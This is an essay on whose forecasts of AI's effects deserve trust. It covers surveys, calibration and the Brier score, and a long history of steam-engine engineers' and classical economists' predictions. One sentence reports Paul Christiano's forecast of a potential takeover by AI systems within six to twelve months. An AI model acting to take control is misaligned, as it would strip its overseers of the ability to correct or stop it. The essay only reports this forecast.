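# Whose forecasts of AI's effects deserve trust, and how reliable experts are about transformative technology

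## Who forecasts what AI will do, and how can a forecast be judged?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what machines will be able to do, when, and how this will affect work, output and society. Governments use them to plan laws, investors to decide where to put money, and students to choose careers. Forecasters survey researchers, read the prices on prediction markets (where people bet on future events), extend past trends in computing power, or write scenarios. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that surveys, markets and computing-power models had all moved towards earlier dates over five years. They also found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often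 reach very different conclusions.

People who build AI or study it closely often forecast very large effects, and it is hard for non-experts to know whether to believe them. Skeptics usually reply that experts have a poor record of forecasting new technology, and that knowing how to build a machine doesn't mean knowing what it will do to the world.

### Who is forecasting

The boldest public forecasts come from insiders, meaning people who build AI systems or work for a company that does. The most prominent are company leaders. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push economic growth to about 10–15% a year, compared with the usual 2% or so in rich countries. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects his forecast along with more extreme ones, including an Anthropic researcher's advice to plan for "economic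 doublings" in the 2030s.

AI researchers are a larger and more mixed group, including both insiders and university scientists with no product to sell. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest published survey of them. It appeared in 2025 but reports answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. In aggregate, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier the date had been 2060, so researchers may well now expect it even sooner than 2047. Some individuals expect much faster change. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, now expected very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months.

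Economists mostly expect AI's effects to be good and fairly ordinary. The Financial Times surveyed 94 of them in autumn 2026, and 54% expected AI to bring significant gains to many or almost all G20 economies over the next decade. The newspaper interpreted the answers as a forecast of growth without mass job losses, according to Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*.

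Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on short-run political and economic questions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys them about AI alongside experts and the public. In one of its surveys, about 80% of each group thought that life at the end of 2030 would not differ much from life in 2026, as EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported in October. In a narrower forecast, superforecasters put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed that figure by July, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

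Sceptics expect AI's capabilities or its effects to be much smaller or slower than insiders say. They come from different professions and doubt different things. The economists Moll and Imas wrote in September 2026 that growth above 10% was "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years and that 4–5% was a more reasonable baseline. Yet they call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI and accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has doubted the capabilities themselves. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast in July 2025 that AI would make great advances in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

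The gap between the growth figures widens as growth compounds. After ten years, an economy growing 4.5% a year is about one and a half times its original size. At 12.5%, the middle of Amodei's range, it is more than three times as large as when it started.

### What a machine can do, when, and what follows

These forecasts are far apart partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a task counts once a machine could do it better and more cheaply than a human worker, even if nobody buys the machine. Amodei's growth figure depends on people buying the machines and reorganizing much of the economy around them.

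A capability forecast is about what a machine will be able to do, and by when. These two parts should be judged separately, since a person can describe the right machine but be wrong by decades about when it will arrive. An effects forecast is about what the technology will do to work, output or society. Deployment, the stage at which hospitals, firms and offices start using a machine, comes between capability and effect, and Sarma and colleagues treat it as a separate step.

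Radiology shows how a capability forecast can be roughly right when an effects forecast is wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because machines would obviously outpace them. His claim about the machines was a capability forecast, and its general direction has held up. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology, according to Prospect magazine, although this doesn't prove that the models outperform radiologists across the whole job. But his advice to stop training people also depended on an effects forecast, that hospitals with such machines would want fewer radiologists. Mayo had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, and he has since withdrawn the prediction. One hospital can't represent the whole profession, but Mayo is a useful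 example because it adopted the technology eagerly and the predicted effect still did not follow.

Forecast dates can change a lot with the wording of the question, which a headline giving a single year doesn't show. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and the other half for the chance that this would happen by a given year. Both questions should lead to the same forecast, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

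The wording of the milestone matters even more. The researchers' 50% date was 2047 for the automation of all *tasks*, but 2116 for the automation of all *occupations*. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability, but both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the date at which "AI researchers expect AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) has chosen one of several wordings, and that choice can shift the date by decades.

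### The steam-engine argument

One argument holds that all this expertise about machines is beside the point where effects are concerned. It runs:

- **Premise.** The engineers who built steam engines did not foresee the Industrial Revolution.
- **Comparison.** AI researchers stand to AI as those engineers stood to steam.
- **Conclusion.** AI researchers need not foresee what AI will do, so their skill at building it is no reason to trust their forecasts of its effects.

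People make the argument with other inventions too. *Against Conflating Expertise*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, replaces the engineer with a master mechanic of printing presses from Gutenberg's time. Its author prefers the historian Yuval Noah Harari to the computer scientist Yann LeCun as a guide to AI's broader implications. The post describes LeCun as an advocate of fewer restrictions on AI, so people who worry about AI can use the argument as well as people who think it is overrated.

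A reader of the post asked whether there are other cases in which outsiders predicted the consequences of an invention better than its inventors did. The reader was asking for a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. Whether steam belongs in that set is a question of historical fact.

### What makes a forecast scoreable

Testing any of these people requires forecasts that can turn out wrong. A forecast can be scored if it has a date, a probability, and a rule for deciding what happened, which forecasters call a "resolution rule."

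A wager that the economist Arnold Kling discussed in November 2026 has all three. The bet is on whether real output per person in the United States will rise by at least 15% in one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Kling read the odds as four to one against, or a probability of 20%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Without the condition about the previous peak, an economy that shrank by a fifth and then grew by 15% would meet the threshold, even though it would still be smaller than it was at the start.

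On 1 December 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that what people expect AI to do will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). The prediction has a date but doesn't specify whose expectations count or how much change is total. In January 2028 an admirer will be able to mark it right and a critic to mark it wrong, and neither will have made a mistake. Conditions can also make a forecast hard to judge. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, but EconoTimes attaches the words "under singularity-like conditions". If output falls short, Clark can reply that the conditions never arrived. The word "could" also protects him, because it allows for output not reaching that figure.

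Careful forecasters run into trouble with resolution rules too. Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of the Millennium Prize class by December 2027. The Millennium Prize problems are a short list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Todd counts his forecast as a bad miss, though he notes that formal validation of the result could take several years. He was badly wrong if the announcement is enough to resolve the question, but the question is still open if the rule requires a validated proof by the deadline.

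### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts that state probabilities can be checked in two ways. The first is calibration, which is how well the probabilities match frequencies. Of all the events to which a person gives 70%, about 70% should happen. The second is whether the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Calibration is valuable, but it can be easy to achieve without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella, because the forecast is the same on wet days and dry ones.

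The Brier score rewards both skills. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by doing that.

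Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters the lowest, and so best, expected score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.16. A forecast of 100% scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.20. A forecast of 60% also has an expected score of 0.20.

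The same arithmetic shows why one hit or miss proves little. If an event's true chance is 80%, a person who says 20% will still get a better score one time in five than a person who says 80%. Over ten independent questions of this kind, the worse forecaster comes out ahead less than 1% of the time. But ten forecasts about ten AI tests over the same eighteen months are not independent. They are closer to one forecast than to ten, because a single year of fast progress raises all the results together.

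Few forecasts about AI can be checked yet, and Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Nobody can score a forecast for 2047, for example. A person's track record, meaning past forecasts scored against what happened, therefore comes mostly from questions that looked only a year or two ahead, and the reader has to guess how well that skill applies to longer-range forecasts.

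### Grounds for trusting a forecaster

One reason to trust a forecaster is that they know the subject. AI researchers know what current systems do badly and which problems have recently been solved, and people at AI companies see systems before the public does. But Grace and colleagues caution that their survey respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting, and may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's course.

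People can be skilled at forecasting without deep knowledge of the subject. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 300 days is much shorter than the decade or more that economists and company leaders are arguing about, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to a technology with few precedents. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026 suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its changing set of questions.

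A listener can also judge a forecast by its argument rather than by the forecaster's credentials. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that they used the same formula but reached very different results because they chose different inputs. Acemoglu and Aghion each hold a Nobel prize in economics, so a listener can't choose between their forecasts by reputation. Comparing the inputs may help, because the listener can check where each one came from and whether newer evidence supports it. This takes work and some knowledge, and a listener who can't judge the inputs has to rely on judging the forecasters and on methods for weighing or combining their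 opinions.

The steam-engine argument is an objection to the first of these grounds, and only for forecasts of effects. It doesn't apply to an AI researcher's forecast of capabilities, or to a forecast of effects that comes with reasons a listener can check.

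## Did the engineers who built steam engines foresee what they would do?

Many of the engineers who built steam engines wrote down what they expected in patents, sales pamphlets, letters and reports, so we can check the steam-engine argument's premise that they did not foresee the Industrial Revolution. That premise is mostly false if it means that they expected steam to stay close to the job it was already doing. But it is nearly true, with one partial exception from 1824, that they did not expect steam to make whole countries steadily richer or to change how people lived.

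### Huygens and Papin

The forecasts began before anyone had a working engine. In Paris in 1673, Christiaan Huygens, the Dutch physicist who invented the pendulum clock, was trying to power a machine with gunpowder. It was an upright tube with a piston at the top. A small charge at the bottom filled the tube with flame and drove most of the air out through leather valves. The weight of the outside air then pushed the piston down, which pulled a rope.

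Huygens thought this machine could raise stones for buildings, set up obelisks, lift water for fountains and grind corn where there was no room for horses. In his notes, published in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XXII* (1950), he also expected it to lead to new kinds of vehicle on land and water, because it was both light and strong. He even thought a flying machine might be possible, though he admitted that this would sound absurd and would take a good deal more science. In a letter to his brother that September, published in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome VII*, he more cautiously suggested a machine that would at least rise into the air with a passenger, but said he did not dare to call it flying.

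Most of the list came true, but the gunpowder engine did not. The powder drove out five sixths of the air in a tube two and a half inches wide, but only half in a tube a foot wide, and doubling the charge hardly helped. In December Huygens found that his latest tube seemed to narrow towards the bottom, which held the piston back. He noted that it would be rather difficult to make a metal cylinder smooth and equally wide all the way down, and it took about a hundred years for anyone to do it well at a large size.

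Huygens deserves only some credit for the list, because anyone with a new source of motion can write down the jobs that horses, wind and water already do. It is much harder to predict which of those jobs the machine will take over, and when.

Denis Papin, a French experimenter, recalled in the letter accompanying his *Machine to raise weights by gunpowder* (1688) that he had seen Huygens's engine tried in front of Colbert, the French minister. In 1690 Papin replaced the gunpowder with a little water. When the water boiled, the steam drove out the air, then left a near vacuum as it cooled. Papin suggested using the engine to drain mines, throw iron shot and drive ships against the wind, and he sketched how several pistons might turn a ship's paddle wheels. Like Huygens, he thought the main difficulty would be making large cylinders.

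### Savery and Newcomen

Thomas Savery, an English military engineer, was the first to sell a steam engine. His 1698 patent covered "motion to all sorts of mill works", according to IET's *Where it all began raising water by fire*. Inventors have good reason to claim as much as they can in a patent, so the patent is weak evidence of what he expected. His sales book is better evidence because it explains how each use would work.

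The engine Savery described in *The Miner's Friend* (1702) had no piston. Steam filled a copper vessel and condensed when cold water was poured over the outside. Air pressure then pushed water up a pipe into the empty vessel, and fresh steam forced that water higher. One engine could lift water sixty to eighty feet, so a deeper mine would need several, stacked one above another. Savery recommended the engine for draining mines and fens, supplying towns with water, and filling cisterns on the roofs of great houses so that servants could put out fires with hoses.

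Savery also wanted his engine to drive mills. The engine could only lift water, so he proposed a mill-house thirty-six feet high with a cistern on the roof. The engine would fill the cistern from a pond, and the water would fall back over an ordinary water wheel. The proposal shows that he was already thinking of steam as a general source of power in 1702.

Savery also forecast his engine's effects. He expected cheaper drainage to make the mining trade "double, if not treble" within a few years. He argued that even the carpenters who made the horse-driven machinery his engine would replace would gain more work than they lost, because cheaper drainage would encourage mine owners to sink more shafts, which would need timber to hold them up. He was right about the direction of mining, and British coal output more than trebled over the following century. But this took much longer than a few years,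 and it mostly happened with other men's engines. Savery's own engine did badly in deep mines because its boilers and joints could not hold steam at the pressure that a high lift required. He had partly foreseen this problem, telling miners that his engine's force was practically unlimited and would raise water a thousand feet if they could make anything strong enough to hold the column.

Savery was strangely timid about using his steam engine on ships. According to Grace's Guide, he had designed a boat with a paddle wheel on each side, worked by a capstan, so that warships could move in calm weather. But all he wrote about powering ships with his engine was that it might be useful and that "I dare not meddle with that matter". He may have left the subject to others because his engine could only lift water and so was not much use for turning a paddle wheel at sea.

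Mine owners bought the engine that Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built at a colliery near Dudley in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and air pressure drove the piston down. The piston pulled one end of a rocking beam, and the other end lifted the pump rods. Newcomen left no known forecast of what the engine would lead to. One early writer, quoted in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, thought the engine let miners go twice as deep as they could with any other machinery.

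The jet of water cooled the cylinder at every stroke, and reheating it with the next charge of steam wasted a great deal of coal. This mattered little at a colliery, where the engine could burn low-value coal from around the pit, but it was a serious problem in Cornwall, which had copper and tin but no coal. Smiles, in *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, quotes a letter warning that four or five Cornish copper mines were about to close because coal was so expensive. So for most of the eighteenth century, a sensible person saw the steam engine as a machine for pumping water out of coal mines.

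### Boulton and Watt

James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker, reduced the waste by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. He patented the idea in 1769. That February, Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer, turned down an offer to make the engine for three counties. He told Watt that this would not be worth his while, but that it would be well worth it "to make engines for all the world".

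In the letter, the line is mainly a point about costs, though it sounds like a vision of the industrial age. Boulton wanted to build a factory beside his own canal, with better tools than anyone could afford for a single engine, and to train workmen to use them. He thought they could make engines a fifth more cheaply than scattered local builders could, and far more accurately. The plan would pay only if the factory sold a lot of engines, so Boulton was forecasting a large market, and he backed the forecast with his own money. He doesn't say in the letter what all these customers would use the engines for.

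John Smeaton, the leading civil engineer of the time, thought the plan would fail. He admired the design when he saw a model at work in Boulton's factory, but he predicted that ordinary workmen would be unable to make such a complicated engine in any number. This was a reasonable view. According to Smiles, Watt had complained for years about "villainous bad workmen", and nearly all his trials with models had failed. But Smeaton did not foresee that someone might change the workmen and their tools. John Wilkinson, an ironmaster, had just built a machine for boring cannon accurately, and he soon used the same approach to bore Watt's cylinders.

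Watt expected demand beyond the mines. In 1775 he wrote to Boulton from London that there would be "an almost unlimited sale" in the West Indies for wheel engines, a design in which the steam turned a wheel directly. He had in mind a price of £100 per horsepower. He understood the market, but he was too hopeful about the machine and never got it to work well enough to sell.

The way Boulton and Watt charged still kept the firm's attention on pumps. They compared the coal that a customer's new engine burned with what a common engine would have burned for the same work, and took a third of the saving, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour*. Watt told Parliament in 1775 that nobody would use his engine unless he could prove that it saved money, and that the performance of the common engines therefore limited his profits. This was a fair way to price a better pump, but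 it couldn't measure the value of an engine in a place that had never had one.

Customers saw wider uses for Watt's engine before it was suited to them. The Hopkin Thomas Project reports that enquiries came in from all types of industry between 1775 and 1778, but the firm mostly built engines for mines, waterworks, brine works and other places that needed to lift water. In 1782 Watt patented an engine in which steam pushed the piston up as well as down. He claimed that this doubled the work from a cylinder of the same size, according to a passage in Tring Local History Museum's *Notes and Extracts on the History of the London & Birmingham Railway*. This design was also much better at turning a shaft evenly, and within a few years Watt's engines were driving machinery in mills and factories.

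### High pressure and the steam carriage

Watt was much more sceptical about two ideas that later made railways possible, high-pressure steam and the steam carriage. He had noted in his 1769 patent that steam well above the pressure of the air could drive a piston by itself, but he considered it too dangerous for the boilers of his day. He included a steam carriage in a patent of 1784, apparently largely to keep others out, since he discouraged his own employee William Murdoch from working on one. In 1786 he complained to Boulton that Murdoch ought to mind the business in hand and leave such schemes to others.

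Watt's doubts about steam carriages were reasonable, because a carriage has to carry its own boiler, water and coal, and his low-pressure engines were much too heavy for that. After Watt's patent ran out in 1800, Richard Trevithick built high-pressure engines in Britain, and in 1804 one of them pulled wagons along an ironworks tramway in Wales. The historian Philip Bagwell, quoted by Tring Local History Museum, counted only 28 locomotives built by 1823, including Trevithick's three, and judged that none of them was clearly better than horses. Watt's doubts held up for some forty years after he patented a steam carriage, so he would have scored well on any forecast with a deadline in his own lifetime.

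Oliver Evans, an American who built high-pressure engines from the early 1800s, had the opposite record. In 1813 he predicted that people would travel between cities in steam-driven coaches at fifteen to twenty miles an hour, leaving Washington in the morning and having supper in New York the same day. He thought the coaches would run on nearly level tracks of wood or iron, with separate lines for each direction. This is a good description of a railway, including the speed of the first ones. Evans died in 1819 without seeing any of it. He had given no date for his prediction, and he had engines to sell.

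### Nicholas Wood's "nonsense"

Few people in 1825 knew as much about locomotives as Nicholas Wood. He managed Killingworth colliery in the north-east of England, where he had worked with George Stephenson, the best-known locomotive builder of the time. The steamindex page *Nicholas Wood* credits him with the device that worked the valves on one of Stephenson's early engines. He had also run experiments on how much a locomotive could pull and how fast.

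Wood, in *A practical treatise on rail-roads, and interior communication in general* (1825), wrote that people had formed "the most ridiculous ideas" of what these engines could do. He had no wish to tell the world that locomotives would travel at 12, 16, 18 or 20 miles an hour, and he thought nothing could do more harm to their adoption than "the promulgation of such nonsense". The speeds he mocked include those Evans had predicted twelve years earlier.

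Wood's experiments supported his view, showing that a locomotive with four-foot wheels could manage six miles an hour. He also recalled that when locomotives first appeared, extravagant hopes led people to use them on unsuitable railways, and the engines then disappointed their supporters. Locomotives still had enthusiasts in 1825, when Thomas Gray published the fifth edition of his *Observations on a General Iron Rail-way* and proposed on the title page that steam should replace horses in all public vehicles. Wood wanted railways to buy locomotives, so he had a reason to keep expectations low.

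People who quote Wood's mistake tend to leave out what he got right. He recommended locomotives based on watching them almost daily for nearly eleven years. He expected them to improve, to carry goods far faster than horses could on canals, and to be "of infinite advantage to commerce". His forecast of what locomotives could do was badly wrong within four years, but his forecast of their effects was about right, which is the opposite of what the steam-engine argument would suggest.

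### The 1829 report on ropes and locomotives

Four years later, the directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had nearly finished their line and still had not decided what would pull the trains. They had ruled out horses because they expected too much traffic. They could buy locomotives or install stationary steam engines along the line to haul the wagons from one engine to the next with ropes. Their own engineers, George Stephenson and his son Robert, built locomotives and strongly favoured them. The directors wanted a second opinion and hired two respected engineers, James Walker and John Rastrick.

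In January 1829 Walker and Rastrick toured the working railways of northern England, measured what the engines could do and collected the owners' accounts. Wood helped them with experiments at Killingworth. Walker's report gives enough detail to follow the calculation. An American publisher reprinted it, along with the case for the other side, in Stephenson, Locke and Booth's *Report to the Directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway* (1831).

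He assumed a ten-horsepower locomotive that travelled at ten miles an hour and pulled thirteen tons of goods, plus the wagons. With three thirty-mile journeys a day, one engine would do 1,170 ton-miles of work. The directors expected to move 4,000 tons a day over the whole line, or 120,000 ton-miles, so they would need 102 engines, each costing about £367 a year to own and run. Rope haulage on two hills, water stations and some smaller items brought the total to £43,471 a year, or 8.36 old pence for each ton carried between Liverpool and Manchester. Walker and Rastrick put the same journey with fixed engines at 6.40 pence, so locomotives looked about 30% more expensive.

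Fuel accounted for nearly all of the difference. At the expected traffic, the gap of 1.96 pence a ton adds up to about £10,200 a year. Tring Local History Museum gives the estimated fuel bills as £13,653 for locomotives and £3,784 for fixed engines, a difference of £9,869. The figure for locomotive fuel was the weakest part of the calculation. Collieries with cheap coal rarely kept accounts of it, and the figures Walker could find ranged from 1.6 to 3 pounds of coal for each ton moved one mile. His best evidence came from the Stockton and Darlington Railway, where drivers had to buy their own coal and so had a reason not to waste it. They used 2.8 pounds, which he lowered to 2.5 to allow for recent improvements in boilers.

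Walker also thought, wrongly, that locomotives could not manage the two hills, which rose one foot in every 96. On the level, friction held back each ton with a force of about 12.4 pounds. On the hill, gravity added another 23.3 pounds, for a total of nearly 36. The locomotive and its tender weighed about ten and a half tons, so they needed about 375 pounds of pull just to climb the hill. A ten-horsepower engine has exactly that much pull at ten miles an hour, so it would reach the top only with nothing behind it. Adding more engines wouldn't help, because each would use all its pull to move itself. Walker's arithmetic was correct for a ten-horsepower engine of that weight.

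The report was fairer to locomotives than its reputation suggests. Walker pointed out that a railway could buy locomotives a few at a time as traffic grew, whereas a rope system had to be complete from the first day. He also noted that a broken rope would stop the whole line, while a broken locomotive would usually stop only its own train. He expected locomotives to improve faster than fixed engines, but apart from the small adjustment for fuel, his cost comparison ignored this. He wrote that he had "reasoned upon the Engines generally in their present state". Anyone who expected locomotives to improve faster should have asked how much improvement would change the result of the comparison.

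### Rainhill

Without accepting or rejecting the recommendation, the directors offered a £500 prize for a locomotive that met their conditions. They held the trials in October 1829 on a level stretch of track at Rainhill, near Liverpool. The judges were Rastrick, Wood and John Kennedy, a Manchester industrialist. Rastrick and Wood therefore had to time engines whose performance might contradict what they had published.

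Only one engine, the Stephensons' *Rocket*, completed the trials. Its boiler turned heat into steam much better than earlier ones because the hot gases passed through many small tubes in the water instead of one large one. steamindex, citing the 1832 edition of Wood's treatise, gives its working speed with a load as 14 miles an hour, and the usual accounts put its top speed at about 29. Two of the losers were also faster than anything Wood had thought sensible. *Sans Pareil*, by Timothy Hackworth, averaged 22.7 miles an hour on its best run before its pump failed. *Novelty*, by John Braithwaite and John Ericsson, pulled more than eleven tons at 20¾ miles an hour and covered one mile without a load in 1 minute 53 seconds, or nearly 32 miles an hour, as Tring Local History Museum reports from the press of the day. It later broke down too.

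Three builders beat 20 miles an hour within four years of Wood calling such speeds nonsense. The trials also showed that locomotives could climb the hills Walker had thought too steep for them, although a steeper slope down to the Liverpool docks still needed ropes.

Rainhill did not show that Walker's fuel figure was wrong. Wood's 1832 table puts *Rocket* at 2.41 pounds of coke per ton-mile, very close to Walker's 2.5 pounds of coal. But it puts two other locomotives, *Phoenix* and *Arrow*, at 1.42 and 1.25 pounds. Coke and coal are different fuels, and the two men may have weighed loads differently. If the figures are roughly comparable, though, then within three years of Walker's report the best locomotives used about half the fuel he had assumed. That would have removed about two thirds of the gap between locomotives and ropes. Robert Stephenson and his colleague Joseph Locke had accepted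 that locomotives would probably always burn more fuel than fixed engines, but they still thought locomotives were the better choice.

Everyone in this dispute was thinking mostly about goods, and the directors had asked Walker what it would cost to move them. Neither side foresaw that the railway, which opened in September 1830, would earn more from passengers than from freight in its first years.

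### Why good engineers got it wrong

Huygens, Savery, Smeaton and Walker were rarely wrong about the engines they knew, and each accurately described a real obstacle. Their mistake was to assume that the obstacle would still be there when it mattered, or to have no idea when it would be overcome.

This was partly because the solution often came from a different trade. A large engine needed a round, smooth cylinder, which Huygens could not get in 1673. Watt could get one after Wilkinson learned to bore cannon. An expert on steam in 1770 had no special reason to know about developments in gun-making. Smeaton's forecast about workmen was in effect a forecast about the machine-tool trade.

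Air pressure also limited how much force an engine could produce for its weight. It is about 15 pounds per square inch, so an engine that relies on it needs a bigger piston to produce more force, which makes the engine heavier. Walker's locomotives used steam at 40 to 50 pounds per square inch, which gives about three times the force from the same piston. This let an engine move itself with force to spare. Anyone who pictured a steam carriage with Watt's kind of engine was right to think it hopeless.

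Every steam engine up to the 1770s was good at lifting water but bad at turning a wheel, so people who wanted to spin cotton or grind flour had to wait, or use the engine to pump water to drive a water wheel. The enquiries that Boulton and Watt received from all kinds of industry show that demand for rotary power already existed. An observer who looked only at how engines were being used could easily have missed it.

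Steam engines helped to solve the problem of their own fuel costs. Savery recommended his engine "especially where coals are cheap", and more than a century later Wood still described locomotives as machines for places where fuel cost almost nothing. But engines drained deeper coal mines, better engines used less coal, and locomotives carried coal cheaply to towns that had none. Each improvement made steam worth using in more places. An engineer who calculated the cost of an engine from the current local price of coal would be right about a single sale but would misjudge how widely steam would be worth using over the next fifty years.

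Evans looks brilliant now, but that doesn't show that the boldest forecasters were the wisest. Huygens's gunpowder engine and Watt's wheel engine also came with bold forecasts, and neither engine succeeded. Wood was right that an earlier set of enthusiasts had been disappointed. Later writers remember the successful forecasts, and nobody has a full list of the failed ones, so we can't say how often confident inventors of the period were right.

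### Growth and a changed society

Sadi Carnot, a young French army engineer who studied engines but did not build them, took the widest view of these engineers. He opened his *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), the book that founded the science of heat engines, by describing what steam was already doing in mines, ships, ironworks and textile mills. He expected it to replace animals, wind and falling water one day as a universal source of power. He saw steamships bringing distant nations closer together, and thought that taking away England's steam engines would ruin the country. He wrote that these engines seemed destined to produce a great revolution in the civilised world.

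Carnot clearly foresaw a changed society, at least in outline. But he was writing more than a century after Newcomen, when steamboats were already in service and steam-driven mills were common in parts of Britain, so he was partly describing what he could see. He did not say how long the revolution would last or how much richer it would make ordinary people.

None of the others went as far as Carnot in the writings described here. Savery expected one industry to double or triple, Boulton expected to sell engines everywhere, Evans expected fast travel, and Wood expected a great benefit to trade. None of them, Carnot included, forecast that output per person would keep rising for generations, which is what most distinguishes the Industrial Revolution from earlier periods of invention. The premise of the steam-engine argument is therefore sound if it means that the engineers did not foresee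 sustained growth, but wrong if it means that they thought they were only building pumps.

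## Did outsiders see the Industrial Revolution better, and what follows for AI?

The steam-engine argument is a reason to doubt engineers, but people still have to rely on someone's forecasts. If outsiders, meaning people who did not build engines, had foreseen the Industrial Revolution, we would have a good reason to prefer outsiders' forecasts of AI's effects. But the most famous outsiders of the period were economists, and they predicted growth, if anything, slightly worse than the engineers did.

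### Economists who expected growth to stop

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a country's soil, climate and position among other countries limited its wealth to a "full complement of riches". Once a country reached that limit, it would grow no richer, and wages and profits would both be low. He thought interest rates showed how close a country was to its limit, because investors in a rich country have used up the best opportunities and must accept a lower return. In peacetime the English government could borrow at 3% and the Dutch government at 2%, so Holland, which Smith considered richer than England for its size, seemed to be close to its limit. According to the historian E. A. Wrigley's lecture *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (2003), Smith thought England was a little further from its limit but saw no way for it to avoid reaching it.

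Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population doubles at regular intervals if nothing checks it, while the food supply can at best grow by a fixed amount in each interval. After eight intervals there would be 256 times as many people and only nine times as much food. In 1817 David Ricardo described how growth would end. As population rose, farmers would have to use poorer land or put more labour into the land they already farmed, and each extra worker would add less food than the one before. Wages would take a growing share of what was left after rent, and profits would shrink until nobody had much reason to invest.

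Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, argues that this reasoning was sound for every economy the three men had studied. Land supplied food, wool, leather, timber, fodder for horses and charcoal for smelting iron. The amount of land was fixed, so more of one meant less of another. In his lecture, Wrigley estimates that plants growing in the United Kingdom could capture energy worth at most about 40 million tons of coal a year. British mines were already producing more than 20 million tons a year in the early nineteenth century, and by 1913 they produced 287 million, about seven times what the country's plants could have supplied. Coal provided heat without using up fields and forests, and the steam engine turned that heat into motion.

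The economists noticed that their country was changing, and *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* points out that they could hardly help being impressed. They gave no date for the end of growth, and some historians doubt that they meant it as a practical forecast. But Wrigley says that all three dismissed the possibility of what later generations called an industrial revolution. The engineers made a smaller mistake, since they mostly said nothing about national growth rather than ruling it out.

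### Ricardo, Babbage and Jevons on machines

Ricardo did better on workers than on growth. He had long assumed that machinery benefited everyone, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* saying he had changed his mind. He imagined a capitalist who pays £13,000 a year in wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, of which the capitalist consumes £2,000 as profit and keeps £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, so the other half produce only £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. He is no poorer, because he owns the machine, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

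Ricardo thought that later investment might give some displaced workers jobs again, and he did not want governments to discourage machinery. His worry about machinery was reasonable. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that workers produced more in the early Industrial Revolution but their pay hardly grew after adjusting for prices. Pay began to keep pace with productivity only in the second half of the nineteenth century. In Manchester, many hand-loom weavers survived on collapsing wages by working 18 hours a day. This doesn't prove that Ricardo was right about the cause, since fast population growth may also have held wages down. But he saw the danger more clearly than Savery, who had expected his engine to create more work even for the carpenters it displaced.

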